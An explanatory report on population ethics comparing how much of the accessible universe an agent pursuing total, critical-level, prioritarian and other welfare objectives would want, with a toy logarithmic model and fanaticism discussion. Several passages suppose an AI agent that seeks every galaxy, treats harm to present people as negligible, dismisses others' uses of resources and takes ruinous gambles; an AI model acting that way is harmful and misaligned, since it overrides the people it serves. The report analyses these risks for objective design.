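# How much of the universe different welfare goals want: total, average, prioritarian and person-affecting views compared

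## Welfare goals, cosmic resources and how to measure demand for them

A welfare objective scores outcomes by how well off individuals are, and an agent with that objective tries to maximise the score. A health ministry that aims to raise the wellbeing of a country's residents has one in rough form, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system instructed to promote human welfare would have one too. Such instructions are incomplete until they specify whose welfare counts and how to combine it. Two well-known methods are to sum everyone's welfare and to average it. These rank outcomes the same way if the same people will exist whatever anyone does, but they can differ when a decision affects how many people will ever exist.

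A very capable agent could use matter and energy from other stars to support new lives or enrich existing ones, and the value of doing either depends on the welfare objective. Objectives can differ in resource appetite and haste. Resource appetite is how much more value additional matter and energy could add under an objective. Haste is the share of attainable value lost for each year of delay in expanding. An objective can combine a large resource appetite with little haste if every reachable galaxy would add value but waiting a thousand years would lose almost none of it.

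### Why a benign goal calls for resources

An agent with a benevolent goal may have reason to seek resources in distant galaxies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general mechanism instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. Resources help because mature technology could turn raw matter and energy to nearly any use, including living beings and computers that run simulated lives. Expansion might also take little effort. Bostrom's argument relies on von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. After one successful launch, the process would continue by itself, so even a modest benefit from the extra resources could justify the initial effort.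 An agent whose goal concerns only one small region can also need resources to protect it. Bostrom restricted the argument to agents that have such technology and face no rivals of similar power.

If expansion requires almost no sacrifice, nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to expand. Welfare goals differ in how strong that reason is, meaning how much an agent would risk or give up elsewhere to obtain another galaxy. That depends on how much the galaxy would advance the goal.

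### The accessible universe

Physics limits how much there is to acquire. The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. The space in between grows faster than the light can cross it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the accessible universe, the region that anyone could in principle still reach from Earth, is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years at today's distances. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies now visible lie within it. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, separately estimates the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, near the bottom of Ord's range.

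The sphere's radius shrinks by about one light year every year, which removes about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the volume. This loss is enormous in absolute terms (Bostrom has counted it in lives) but tiny as a proportion. By Ord's figures, waiting 50 million years would lose 1 per cent of the region, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, including ours, would remain, because gravity holds them together against the expansion.

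### Four ways of adding up welfare

A population axiology is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, including outcomes that differ in how many people exist and who they are. Greaves surveys the main candidates in *Population axiology*. A small example distinguishes most of them. Suppose a settlement has 100 people, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, and an agent could add 100 newcomers, each with a lifetime welfare of 6, without affecting anyone already there.

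On the total view, an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare. The newcomers raise the sum from 1,000 to 1,600, so adding them is an improvement. The sum only makes sense if the welfare scale has a zero point, which philosophers usually place where a life becomes worth living. On a variant called the critical-level view, a new life adds only the amount by which its welfare exceeds a set level. If that level is 5, each newcomer adds 1 instead of 6. If it is 7, each newcomer subtracts 1, despite having a life worth living.

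On the average view, an outcome is better when welfare per individual is higher. Adding the newcomers would lower the average from 10 to 8, so on this view the agent should not add them, even though doing so would harm nobody.

The prioritarian view differs from the total view even when the population is fixed. It is a sum of welfare in which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose a doctor has one dose of medicine, which could raise Ann's welfare from 4 to 9 or Bea's from 16 to 23. The total view favours Bea, who would gain 7 where Ann would gain 5. One simple way to give priority to the worse off is to count each person by the square root of her welfare. Ann's contribution would then rise from 2 to 3, and Bea's from 4 to about 4.8, so the prioritarian view favours Ann. This extra weight applies to welfare itself, not to the resources that produce it. People who hold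 any of these views can accept that a loaf of bread does more good for a hungry person than for a well-fed one. Greaves sets prioritarian versions aside for simplicity but notes that one could easily construct them for each of the other theories. This comparison uses the prioritarian counterpart of the total view.

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, usually those who exist already or will exist anyway. The settlement's 100 original members fare equally well with or without the newcomers, so adding the newcomers makes things neither better nor worse. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's well-known summary: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Versions differ over which people count. Presentists count only people who exist now. Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whichever option the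 agent chooses, which may include people not yet born. Other versions start from harm, measured against how well people could have fared, or hold that outcomes with different populations are not comparable. The versions that pick out a group are convenient for a question about resources, because the group's size determines how many people an agent has to provide for.

All of these views have serious problems. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of flourishing people, some vastly larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. On the average view, it can be better to add a few people with miserable lives than many people with good but below-average lives, because the larger group pulls the average down further. Even more strangely, presentism implies that a future of bliss and a future of torment are equally good if the people in them are not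 yet born. Several philosophers have also proved impossibility theorems, which show that no population axiology can meet all the conditions in certain attractive sets. Anyone writing a welfare objective for a powerful agent therefore has no settled theory to rely on, and it is useful to know what each view would lead the agent to do.

### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal's demand for resources depends on how its attainable value, the highest score it can reach with a given amount of resources, grows as that amount increases. Satiable goals gain rapidly less from each additional unit. For example, a modest budget would achieve nearly all of the goal of vaccinating every child on Earth, and a second planet's worth of material would add almost nothing. Insatiable goals gain in proportion to resources. Bostrom's standard example of a pointless final goal, making as many paperclips as possible,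 is insatiable because twice the metal makes twice as many paperclips. Whether a goal is satiable does not depend on whether it is benevolent.

Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia*, on how much of its potential value the future is likely to attain, similarly divides views into linear and bounded. On a linear view, each parcel of resources contributes to the world's value independently of the others, so value grows in proportion to resources. On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, however many resources there are. Bounded and linear views correspond closely to satiable and insatiable goals, but the match is inexact in two ways that matter later.

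A goal can be satiable even if the value it can attain has no ceiling. Suppose that attainable value grows with the logarithm of resources. Each doubling of the stock then adds the same amount of value, so enough doublings will take value past any given number. But the second doubling takes twice as many new resources as the first, and the tenth takes 512 times as many as the first. The goal is satiable because each additional unit of resources adds less value than the one before.

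A bounded goal can also behave like an insatiable one if its ceiling is far enough away, as Forethought notes. If a goal's gains begin to diminish only after a trillion galaxies, an agent confined to 20 billion would value each additional galaxy about as much as the last. Whether a goal counts as satiable therefore depends on the resources available, which here are those of the accessible universe.

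### A simple model

To compare the views, we need to apply each one to the same resources and the same lives. The model below is a deliberately crude illustration created for this report.

One unit of resources can support one life at subsistence, the level where life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so a stock of *R* units can support *R* such lives at one time. A life that receives *r* units has a welfare of ln *r*, the natural logarithm of *r*. Welfare is zero at one unit and negative below it. It is 2.3 at 10 units, 4.6 at 100 and 6.9 at 1,000, and each doubling of resources adds 0.69. An extra unit always improves a life, but the formula assumes that it adds less to a rich life than to a poor one, and this assumption has large consequences.

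The agent decides how many lives to support and how to share the stock among them. The attainable value, *V(R)*, is the best score it can reach under a given view. In the table, *r* is each life's share.

| View | Score that the agent maximises | What the agent can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of ln *r* over all lives | Number of lives, share of each |
| Critical-level | Sum of (ln *r* − *c*) over all lives, where *c* is the critical level | Number of lives, share of each |
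| Prioritarian | Sum of *f*(ln *r*) over all lives, where *f* rises ever more slowly as welfare rises and *f*(0) = 0 | Number of lives, share of each |
| Average | Sum of ln *r* over all lives, divided by the number of lives | Number of lives, share of each |
| Person-affecting | Sum of ln *r* over a fixed group of people | Share of each member of the group |

The model bases the size of the stock on a round number that Bostrom has used for such estimates, 10 billion people for each star. The Milky Way, taken as 100 billion stars, then holds 10²¹ units. The accessible universe, taken as 20 billion galaxies of the same size, holds 2 × 10³¹ units. It has about 2 × 10²¹ stars in all, the same as the count in *A Map of the Universe*. That paper uses 200 billion stars for the Milky Way, twice the model's figure, but a factor of two makes little difference at this scale.

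The assumption that galaxies are equal is a bigger worry, because the Milky Way is brighter than most. Ord puts the power of its starlight at about 4 × 10³⁷ watts and that of the whole accessible universe at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. That is a ratio of one billion, but the model uses 20 billion. If starlight is the right measure of what a galaxy can support, the model overstates the increase from one galaxy to all of them by a factor of about 20.

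The figure for the accessible universe is also an upper limit, and real civilisations might never come close to it. It assumes travel at close to the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so at a tenth of that speed an agent could reach only a thousandth as much. About 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. The accessible region has a fixed edge only if the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as it does in the standard cosmological model. Ord warns that this is not settled science, and that the limits would need to be reanalysed if the acceleration did not continue.

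The model also leaves out time. It covers lives at one moment, whereas a population axiology ranks whole histories, with everyone who ever lives in them. In a real expansion the resources would arrive slowly. Even at the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range. The agent might also get more out of the resources by saving them. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. By Ord's account, a civilisation that waited might therefore run vastly more computation on the same fuel, although other researchers have questioned the benefit. The model also omits rival civilisations and the background population, meaning all the individuals whose number and welfare the choice does not change. And it gives every mind the same human-like returns to resources. Some of these omissions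 would change the ranking of the views, and they are added back one at a time after the basic results.

### Three yardsticks

In the model, the share of attainable value that the agent could reach with the Milky Way alone is *V*(10²¹) divided by *V*(2 × 10³¹). If the share is close to one, a single galaxy provides nearly everything the goal requires, and the other 20 billion add little. For a goal whose value rises strictly in proportion to resources, the share is one 20-billionth, and Forethought gives the same figure for an ideal society that fills the Milky Way and stops there. Calculating the share requires a zero point for value. Forethought sets zero at human extinction, but the average welfare of no people is undefined, so the model sets zero at the welfare of a subsistence life for every view.

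Appetite also shows in the gambles an agent would take. Suppose an agent could bet all its resources on a fair coin toss, doubling them if it wins and losing them all if it doesn't. If it maximises its expected score, it should accept when half of *V*(2*R*) is more than *V*(*R*), meaning that doubling the resources more than doubles the value. An agent with a strictly proportional goal would be indifferent, and the slightest improvement in the odds would make it bet everything. An agent with a satiable goal would refuse unless a win was close to certain. Under the logarithm, a living person with no resources would have infinitely negative welfare, which would rule out the gamble whatever the odds, so a lost bet counts as leaving no lives, with a score of zero.

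This test follows Forethought's definition of amounts of value, on which one future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the first, with extinction as the alternative, is better than the second for certain. The essay also describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people who stay within the solar system. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth far more than a guarantee of that utopia. Most people would find such a bet appalling. An agent that would take it is dangerous in a way that the share of value reached with one galaxy does not fully measure.

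The share and the gamble can give different results because the share compares one galaxy with 20 billion, while the gamble involves only the next doubling. For example, a goal might gain in proportion to the number of galaxies up to ten, and nothing after that. With only the Milky Way, an agent with this goal would have a tenth of what it could attain and would be indifferent to the coin toss. Once it had ten galaxies, it would refuse any bet.

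Haste measures urgency as the share of a goal's attainable value lost with each year of delay. The accessible universe loses one part in 5 billion of its resources each year, and the effect of that loss depends on how sensitive attainable value, *V*, is to the stock of resources, *R*. If 1 per cent fewer resources means 1 per cent less value, the goal loses one part in 5 billion of its value per year. If it means only 0.1 per cent less value, the loss is one part in 50 billion. In symbols, haste is *R* × *V*′(*R*) / *V*(*R*), divided by 5 billion, where *V*′(*R*) is the value of one more unit of resources. Other factors can add to haste, such as the deaths of people whose welfare counts, or pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later.

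A made-up goal that belongs to none of the four views can illustrate these measures. Suppose its attainable value grows with the square root of resources. With the Milky Way alone, an agent could achieve about one part in 140,000 of the value that the accessible universe would allow, so the goal's appetite is large. The agent would still refuse the coin toss, because doubling the resources multiplies the value by only 1.41. It would accept only with at least a 71 per cent chance of winning. The goal's haste is one part in 10 billion a year. Ord points out that for a strictly proportional goal, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. For the square-root goal, half that improvement would be enough.

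## The total view: twice the resources, twice the value

An agent that follows the total view can improve an outcome by making existing people happier or by creating more happy people, and it has no reason to prefer either. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the field, gives the formula as *N* × *Q*, the number of individuals times their average welfare. A world of 100 people at welfare 10 is therefore exactly as good as a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Extra resources may do less and less to raise *Q* once people are rich, but the agent can keep raising *N* for as long as it has material to support new lives, which is why it wants so many resources.

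### The case for summing welfare

The simplest argument for the total view is that a happy life is good, and more of a good thing is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a principle of this kind by asking whether it matters who benefits. Suppose one woman can have a treatment that will spare her future child an illness. Another can avoid the illness only by postponing her pregnancy, in which case she will have a different, healthier child. Parfit thought that both women ought to act, and that it makes no difference that the second woman would have a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* says that a straightforward way to capture this judgement is to hold that, other things being equal, the best outcome has the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. The example only partly supports the total view, because each woman has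 one child whatever she does, and the average view gives the same answer when the number of people is fixed.

The settlement of 100 people at welfare 10 can illustrate Parfit's mere addition paradox. If 100 newcomers join at welfare 6, nobody is worse off, so most people would agree that the larger settlement is no worse than the original. If all 200 people instead had a welfare of 8.5, total welfare, average welfare and equality would all improve, so this outcome seems better than the unequal one. But then it is also better than the original settlement, where everyone had 10. Repeating these two steps enough times leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than the original settlement.

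Avoiding that conclusion requires rejecting a step in the argument. Defenders of the total view think that would be worse than accepting the conclusion. They say that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still, by definition, worth living. They also point out that the total view meets every other condition in the main impossibility theorems. Many people still find the conclusion unbelievable, but the paradox at least shows that it doesn't arise only from adding up welfare.

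The total view is additive, and this is the feature that matters to an agent deciding how much to acquire. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a view additive if the value of a world is a sum of separate contributions, one from each individual. On any such view, the value of future people depends linearly on how many there are. In their example, 10 billion people exist, all with welfare 1. An agent can either raise everyone to 2 or leave them alone and create new people with welfare 1.5. The first option adds 10 billion to the total. The second adds more if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people, and each further person adds another 1.5.

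### The replication argument

On the total view, doubling an agent's resources at least doubles the value it can attain, whichever theory of welfare is correct. Suppose an agent has found the best possible use of one galaxy. If it gets a second galaxy like the first, it can do the same thing there. Each life contributes to the total independently of the others, so the second galaxy adds as much value as the first. The agent might also find a better way to use the two galaxies together. In symbols, *V*(2*R*) ≥ 2*V*(*R*), where *V*(*R*) is the most value attainable with resources *R* and is assumed to be positive. The same reasoning applies to each further doubling, so value never levels off.

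The argument works even if each person's welfare levels off quickly as they get more resources. Someone who has eaten one dinner gets little from a second, but another person would get as much from it as the first person got from theirs. The agent therefore has a reason to use extra resources to create more people.

A second galaxy could double the value even if an exact copy of the first would add nothing, because the agent could fill it with different people who are equally well off. A stronger objection to doubling is that variety is itself part of what makes a world good, and that new kinds of life become harder to find as the population grows. Bostrom considered this in 2003 and replied that it would make little difference as long as some significant part of value kept adding up. If half the value of the first galaxy came from variety, which soon ran out, and half came from welfare,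 the value from welfare would still double with each doubling of resources and would eventually make up nearly all of the total.

Replication sets a minimum for how fast value grows, so in principle value could grow faster than resources. For example, a larger civilisation can benefit from more specialisation and trade. Forethought assumes that these gains stop mattering at large enough scales, where matter is spread roughly evenly and one region offers about the same opportunities as another. The assumption is plausible for galaxies so far apart that their inhabitants could barely communicate, but it may not hold for the step from one planet to two.

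### Working the model

In the model, the agent divides *R* units of resources among *n* lives. An equal split is best, because moving a unit from a richer life to a poorer one raises the sum. Each life then gets *R*/*n* units, and the score is *n* ln(*R*/*n*).

Creating one more life adds that life's welfare, ln(*R*/*n*), but leaves slightly fewer resources for everyone else, which lowers their combined welfare by 1. The agent should therefore keep adding lives until the welfare of each one has fallen to 1. That happens when each life gets *e* units (about 2.72), because the natural logarithm of *e* is 1. The table shows how the total changes when an agent divides 1,000 units among different numbers of lives.

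| Units per life | Number of lives | Welfare of each life | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.69 | 347 |
| 2.72 | 368 | 1 | 368 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.3 | 230 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 7 |

With the best division there are *R*/*e* lives, each contributing 1, so *V*(*R*) = *R*/*e*. The graph of value against resources is a straight line. The Milky Way would support about 3.7 × 10²⁰ lives, and the accessible universe about 7.4 × 10³⁰.

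These lives are good but modest. Everyone lives on less than three times what subsistence requires, although the same resources could make a smaller population much richer. This is a mild case of the Repugnant Conclusion, and it depends on the logarithmic formula for welfare. Under a different formula, the lives with the most welfare per unit of resources might each require far more resources, but the agent would still create as many of those lives as it could. Super-beneficiaries, for instance, would make the line steeper.

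As with any strictly proportional goal, the agent would value the last galaxy as much as the first. The Milky Way alone would provide one 20-billionth of the attainable value, and each year of delay would lose one 5-billionth of it.

The agent is also indifferent to the even coin toss, and at slightly better odds it would probably ruin itself. Suppose it has a 50.1 per cent chance of winning and can bet again after each win. It would take every bet, because each one raises the expected value that it maximises. If it plans to bet 20 times in a row, its expected resources rise by about 4 per cent, but its chance of having anything left at the end is about one in a million.

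### Critical levels make the line less steep

Critical-level views add up welfare but avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because a huge population of lives below the critical level, *c*, makes the world worse. The total view is the special case in which *c* is zero. A high critical level might seem to restrain an agent's expansion, since it would make many possible lives not worth creating.

In the model, the agent now maximises *n*(ln(*R*/*n*) − *c*). It again adds lives until each contributes 1, but each life must have a welfare of 1 + *c*, which takes *e*^(1+*c*) units of resources. The maximum value is *R*/*e*^(1+*c*).

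| Critical level | Units per life | Attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 2.72 | 0.37 × *R* |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.14 × *R* |
| 2 | 20 | 0.05 × *R* |
| 5 | 403 | 0.0025 × *R* |

A critical level of 5 reduces the number of lives by a factor of about 150 and makes each of them far richer. But attainable value is still proportional to resources, so the higher standard for new lives gives the agent no reason to settle for fewer galaxies. The Milky Way still provides one 20-billionth of attainable value, and the agent is still indifferent to the coin toss.

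The one exception is that the agent would have no reason to create anyone if no life could reach the critical level, whatever resources it had. This can't happen in the model, where welfare rises without limit, but it could if there were a ceiling on how good a life can be. Moving the critical level from just below that ceiling to just above it would change the agent's goal from filling the universe with near-perfect lives to creating no one. It would therefore be risky to rely on a critical level to limit an AI's expansion, because the outcome would depend on how good a life can be, which nobody knows.

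Positive critical levels also have an ugly implication. Suppose *c* is 5. Adding one person who suffers terribly, with a welfare of −10, lowers the score by 15. Adding 20 people with a welfare of 4 lowers it by 20, although all 20 are glad to be alive. The agent should therefore prefer to create the person who suffers. *Population Ethics* describes a way to avoid this, the critical-range view, which replaces the single level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. Adding a life above the range still makes the world better, so a galaxy full of such lives is always worth adding.

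### Bostrom's count of lives

The argument so far about how value grows with resources doesn't depend on how many people a star can support. Bostrom's 2003 estimate gives an idea of the possible numbers. He estimated how many lives humanity forgoes while it leaves unsettled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

Bostrom took the supercluster to contain 10¹³ stars. On an estimate he cited, a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, so all the stars together could perform 10⁵⁵. A typical estimate of the human brain's processing power is 10¹⁷ operations a second or less, and Bostrom thought simulating a convincing environment for each mind would add little to this. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about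 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom also made an estimate without simulated minds. It assumes 10 billion people per star, as the model does, which gives 10²³ people in the supercluster and a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Some of these inputs are much more speculative than others. The number of stars is a rough figure, but astronomers can check it. Nobody has built a computer like the one in the estimate, and its capacity depends on an advanced form of molecular nanotechnology that exists only in outline. The figure for the brain assumes that processing power is the right measure of what it takes to run a mind. The biggest assumption is that a simulated person would have experiences at all, and that their life would count as much as anyone else's. Wilkinson (2020) makes the same assumption about artificial lives in *In defense of fanaticism* and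 cites arguments for it. The biological version avoids these problems, although Bostrom assumed its figure for each star rather than deriving it.

The biological and digital estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. For a total-view agent, this changes the value of every galaxy by the same factor, so the Milky Way's share of attainable value stays the same. The difference matters when the agent weighs distant resources against people alive now. A single star could support about as many people as Earth does today on the biological estimate, and 10²⁵ on the digital one. If the digital estimate is right, any harm to the present population would seem negligible to the agent compared with the value of one more star.

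### Most of the universe, used in the right way

In their essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how hard it would be to reach a "mostly-great" future, meaning one at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. They argue that on linear views, of which the total view is the standard example, civilisation would have to use almost all the accessible resources, and use them in a very specific way.

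The first condition follows from arithmetic. If value is proportional to resources, a civilisation with less than half the resources can't reach half the value unless it uses them better than the best future would.

Their second condition depends on how much the possible uses of resources differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all others. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow distributions like this, and some evidence suggests that experiences do too. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Future minds might also be capable of experiences that no human has had. Since a linear view values each parcel of resources separately, there should be some most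 efficient arrangement, perhaps a planet with a long history or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The best future would consist of as many copies of that arrangement as possible.

The evidence for this condition is much weaker. The survey was preliminary, and patterns in wealth or city size are poor evidence about which minds would have the most welfare. The simple model also leaves more room for error, since any share between about 1.3 and 14.5 units per life gives at least half the maximum total. But the model varies only how much each life receives, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are concerned with differences between kinds of life. Even in the model, a universe in which everyone has 100 units and a welfare of 4.6 would achieve only an eighth of the total possible with more people and less for each, though its inhabitants would have no reason to feel that anything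 was missing.

This affects how an agent would treat resources that others already control. If most uses of a galaxy achieve only a small fraction of its potential, a total-view agent could consider a galaxy full of happy people living as they choose almost as wasteful as an empty one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers a case in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 per cent of that value in expectation, while making sure that any surviving civilisation used its resources in the best way would add 72 per cent. He says these figures are close to his own views. MacAskill hopes for a future in which many moral outlooks can flourish, but an agent certain of the total view would be less tolerant of people who disagreed about what to build.

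### Fanaticism

The total view has its strangest consequences when combined with expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any guaranteed outcome, however good, and any probability, however small, some large enough payoff at that probability would be better. His example is a donor with $2,000. The donor could buy bednets that would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value still favours the research, and would even if the bednets saved a billion lives.

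Critical-level and prioritarian views lead to the same answer. The reasoning also applies to disasters. Russell (2021) writes in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that fanaticism implies that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

The size of the accessible universe limits the risks such an agent would take, provided the agent is certain of that size. If 20 billion galaxies are the largest possible prize, an agent that controls the Milky Way won't risk it for less than a one in 20 billion chance of getting everything. If it controls only the solar system, the figure is about one in 2 × 10²¹. These are already very poor odds, and an agent that is uncertain about the limits might accept worse. Wilkinson's research project, for example, would probably fail because the universe probably has the wrong structure for it. But an agent that gives even a tiny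 probability to physical theories on which resources are vastly larger, or infinite, could base its decisions almost entirely on those theories.

Bostrom later estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² happy lives. This has led to the argument that, if the figure has just a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by one billionth of a percentage point is worth 10³⁹ lives in expectation, far more than the number of people alive today. In his paper *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney calls such reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should determine how one lives.

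An obvious remedy is to cap value, so that no prize can be large enough to justify an absurd bet. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this has drawbacks too. They imagine the devil offering a dying person a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years of happy life on offer by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by a tenth of a per cent. Every trade looks worth accepting, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day. To avoid this outcome, we must either accept that a tiny increase in risk can outweigh any increase in the prize, however large, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

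Refusing can also lead to odd results when a good outcome was already unlikely. Suppose a raffle has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that 99 per cent of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1 per cent save 999. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further round of changes multiplies the larger prize by ten and takes one life off the smaller prize. After 1,000 rounds, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If value is capped and 1,000 lives are close to the cap, the final raffle is worse than the original, so at least one of the apparent improvements made things worse.

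A cap also makes present choices depend on places that no one can affect. If the universe's value is already close to the cap, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value. It seems absurd that the importance of helping them depends on what happened in distant galaxies long ago.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than its alternatives. He argues that the intuition against it is weak evidence because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a one in a million chance. This is some reason to distrust reactions to extreme gambles, but much less reason to build an agent that would accept them, particularly when the agent's own estimates of minute probabilities might be wrong.

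An agent can keep the total view and change how it handles risk. Tarsney points out that the standard axioms of rational choice don't require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved, even if the value of saving lives rises in proportion to their number. He looks for a principle that would favour maximising expected value in ordinary cases without requiring it in Pascalian ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that someone could accept both a linear view of value and a ban on fanatical gambles. The simplest such ban ignores any outcome below some threshold of probability. Beckstead and Thomas explain that this rule could dismiss even a likely benefit, such as ten years of happy life, because the benefit can be divided into countless slightly different ways those years might go, each improbable enough to ignore. A better rule might stop an agent from staking everything on remote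 chances, but the agent would still want every galaxy it could acquire safely.

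## The prioritarian view: as much demand as the total view, spread over more minds

A prioritarian agent that can create new lives wants every galaxy as much as a total-view agent does. Giving priority to the worse off restrains its demand for resources only if the same people exist whatever it does. In that case, the agent loses interest in enriching people who have plenty, because a gain matters less the better off its recipient already is.

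### The case for priority

Parfit set out the view in a 1991 lecture, starting from a choice described by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. The healthy child would do better in a suburb, but the other could get treatment in the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives Parfit's numbers. In the suburb, the healthy child would have a welfare of 25 and the other 9. In the city, they would have 20 and 10. Total welfare is higher in the suburb, but the city is better for the child who is much worse off.

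One possible reason to choose the city is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit pointed out that it would then be better in one way if the healthy child became as badly off as the other, even though this would help nobody. His own view gives people more priority the worse off they are, regardless of what anyone else has. In his analogy, people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

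The legal theorist Matthew Adler argues from competing claims. Each person has a claim to the outcome in which they would be better off. When two people stand to gain the same amount, the worse-off person has the stronger claim, if their levels of welfare affect the strength of their claims at all. Moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is therefore an improvement if it narrows the gap between them, whereas on the total view it makes no difference.

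The score is the sum of *f*(*w*), where *w* is a person's lifetime welfare and *f* can be any function that is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. The square root gives fairly mild priority to the worse off. With it, the suburb still scores higher for Nagel's family, at 8 (√25 + √9) against about 7.6 for the city (√20 + √10). The function −1/*w* gives more priority to the worse off, and the city then scores slightly higher, at −0.150 against −0.151.

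### When the population is fixed

If the agent can't add people, its returns diminish twice, because extra resources add less and less to a person's welfare and extra welfare adds less and less to the score. In the model, raising someone from 10 units of resources to 100 adds 2.3 to their welfare, and so does each further tenfold increase. When the score uses the square root of welfare, the first of these steps adds 0.63 to the score, the second 0.48 and the third 0.41. The agent's demand for resources therefore falls faster than it would on the total view.

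Concavity also makes the agent cautious on people's behalf, sometimes more cautious than they would want. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve imagine a woman, Anandi, who will develop either a slight or a severe impairment, with equal probability. Her doctor must choose a treatment before anyone knows which. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the first treatment would leave her with a welfare of 4 or 7, and the second with 2 or 10. The second is the better bet for her, with an expected welfare of 6 against 5.5, but if the agent scores welfare by its square root, the first has the higher expected score.

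Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this is a mistake, because nobody else's interests compete with Anandi's. Some prioritarians reply that the weighting applies only to conflicts between people. Others accept the result, arguing that helping Anandi is more urgent in the future where she is badly off. Either way, this caution applies to how well a given person fares, not to how many people there will be.

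### When the agent can add lives

An agent that can create people can start new lives instead of further enriching existing ones, and the first units of welfare in a life count the most. Holtug (2007) points out in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* that it is then better to create someone with a welfare of 10 than to give 10 more to an existing person whose welfare is already positive. This is because the new person's gain starts from a lower level, not because new people get special treatment.

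In the model, the agent now maximises *n*√ln(*R*/*n*), where *n* is the number of lives, and an equal split is still best. Giving each life 1 per cent more resources means supporting about 1 per cent fewer lives, so it is worthwhile only if each life's score, the square root of its welfare, rises by more than 1 per cent. This is true only until welfare reaches 0.5. At that point each life gets about 1.65 units of resources, compared with 2.72 under the total view, so there are about 65 per cent more lives, each with half the welfare.

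The table shows what happens to 1,000 units as priority gets stronger.

| Score for each life | Units per life | Number of lives | Welfare of each life | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (total view) | 2.72 | 368 | 1 | 368 |
| Square root of *w* | 1.65 | 607 | 0.5 | 303 |
| Fourth root of *w* | 1.28 | 779 | 0.25 | 195 |
| Tenth root of *w* | 1.11 | 905 | 0.1 | 90 |

An agent that gives more priority to the badly off creates more people and leaves each of them closer to subsistence. This result is odd because the view is motivated by concern for the badly off.

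In every row, attainable value is still proportional to resources, because a second galaxy can support the same number of lives at the same welfare. With the square root, *V*(*R*) is about 0.43 × *R*. The Milky Way provides one 20-billionth of the attainable value, as on the total view, and the agent hurries just as much and treats the coin toss the same way. This would be true even if *f* capped the value of a single life, because the agent could always add another life.

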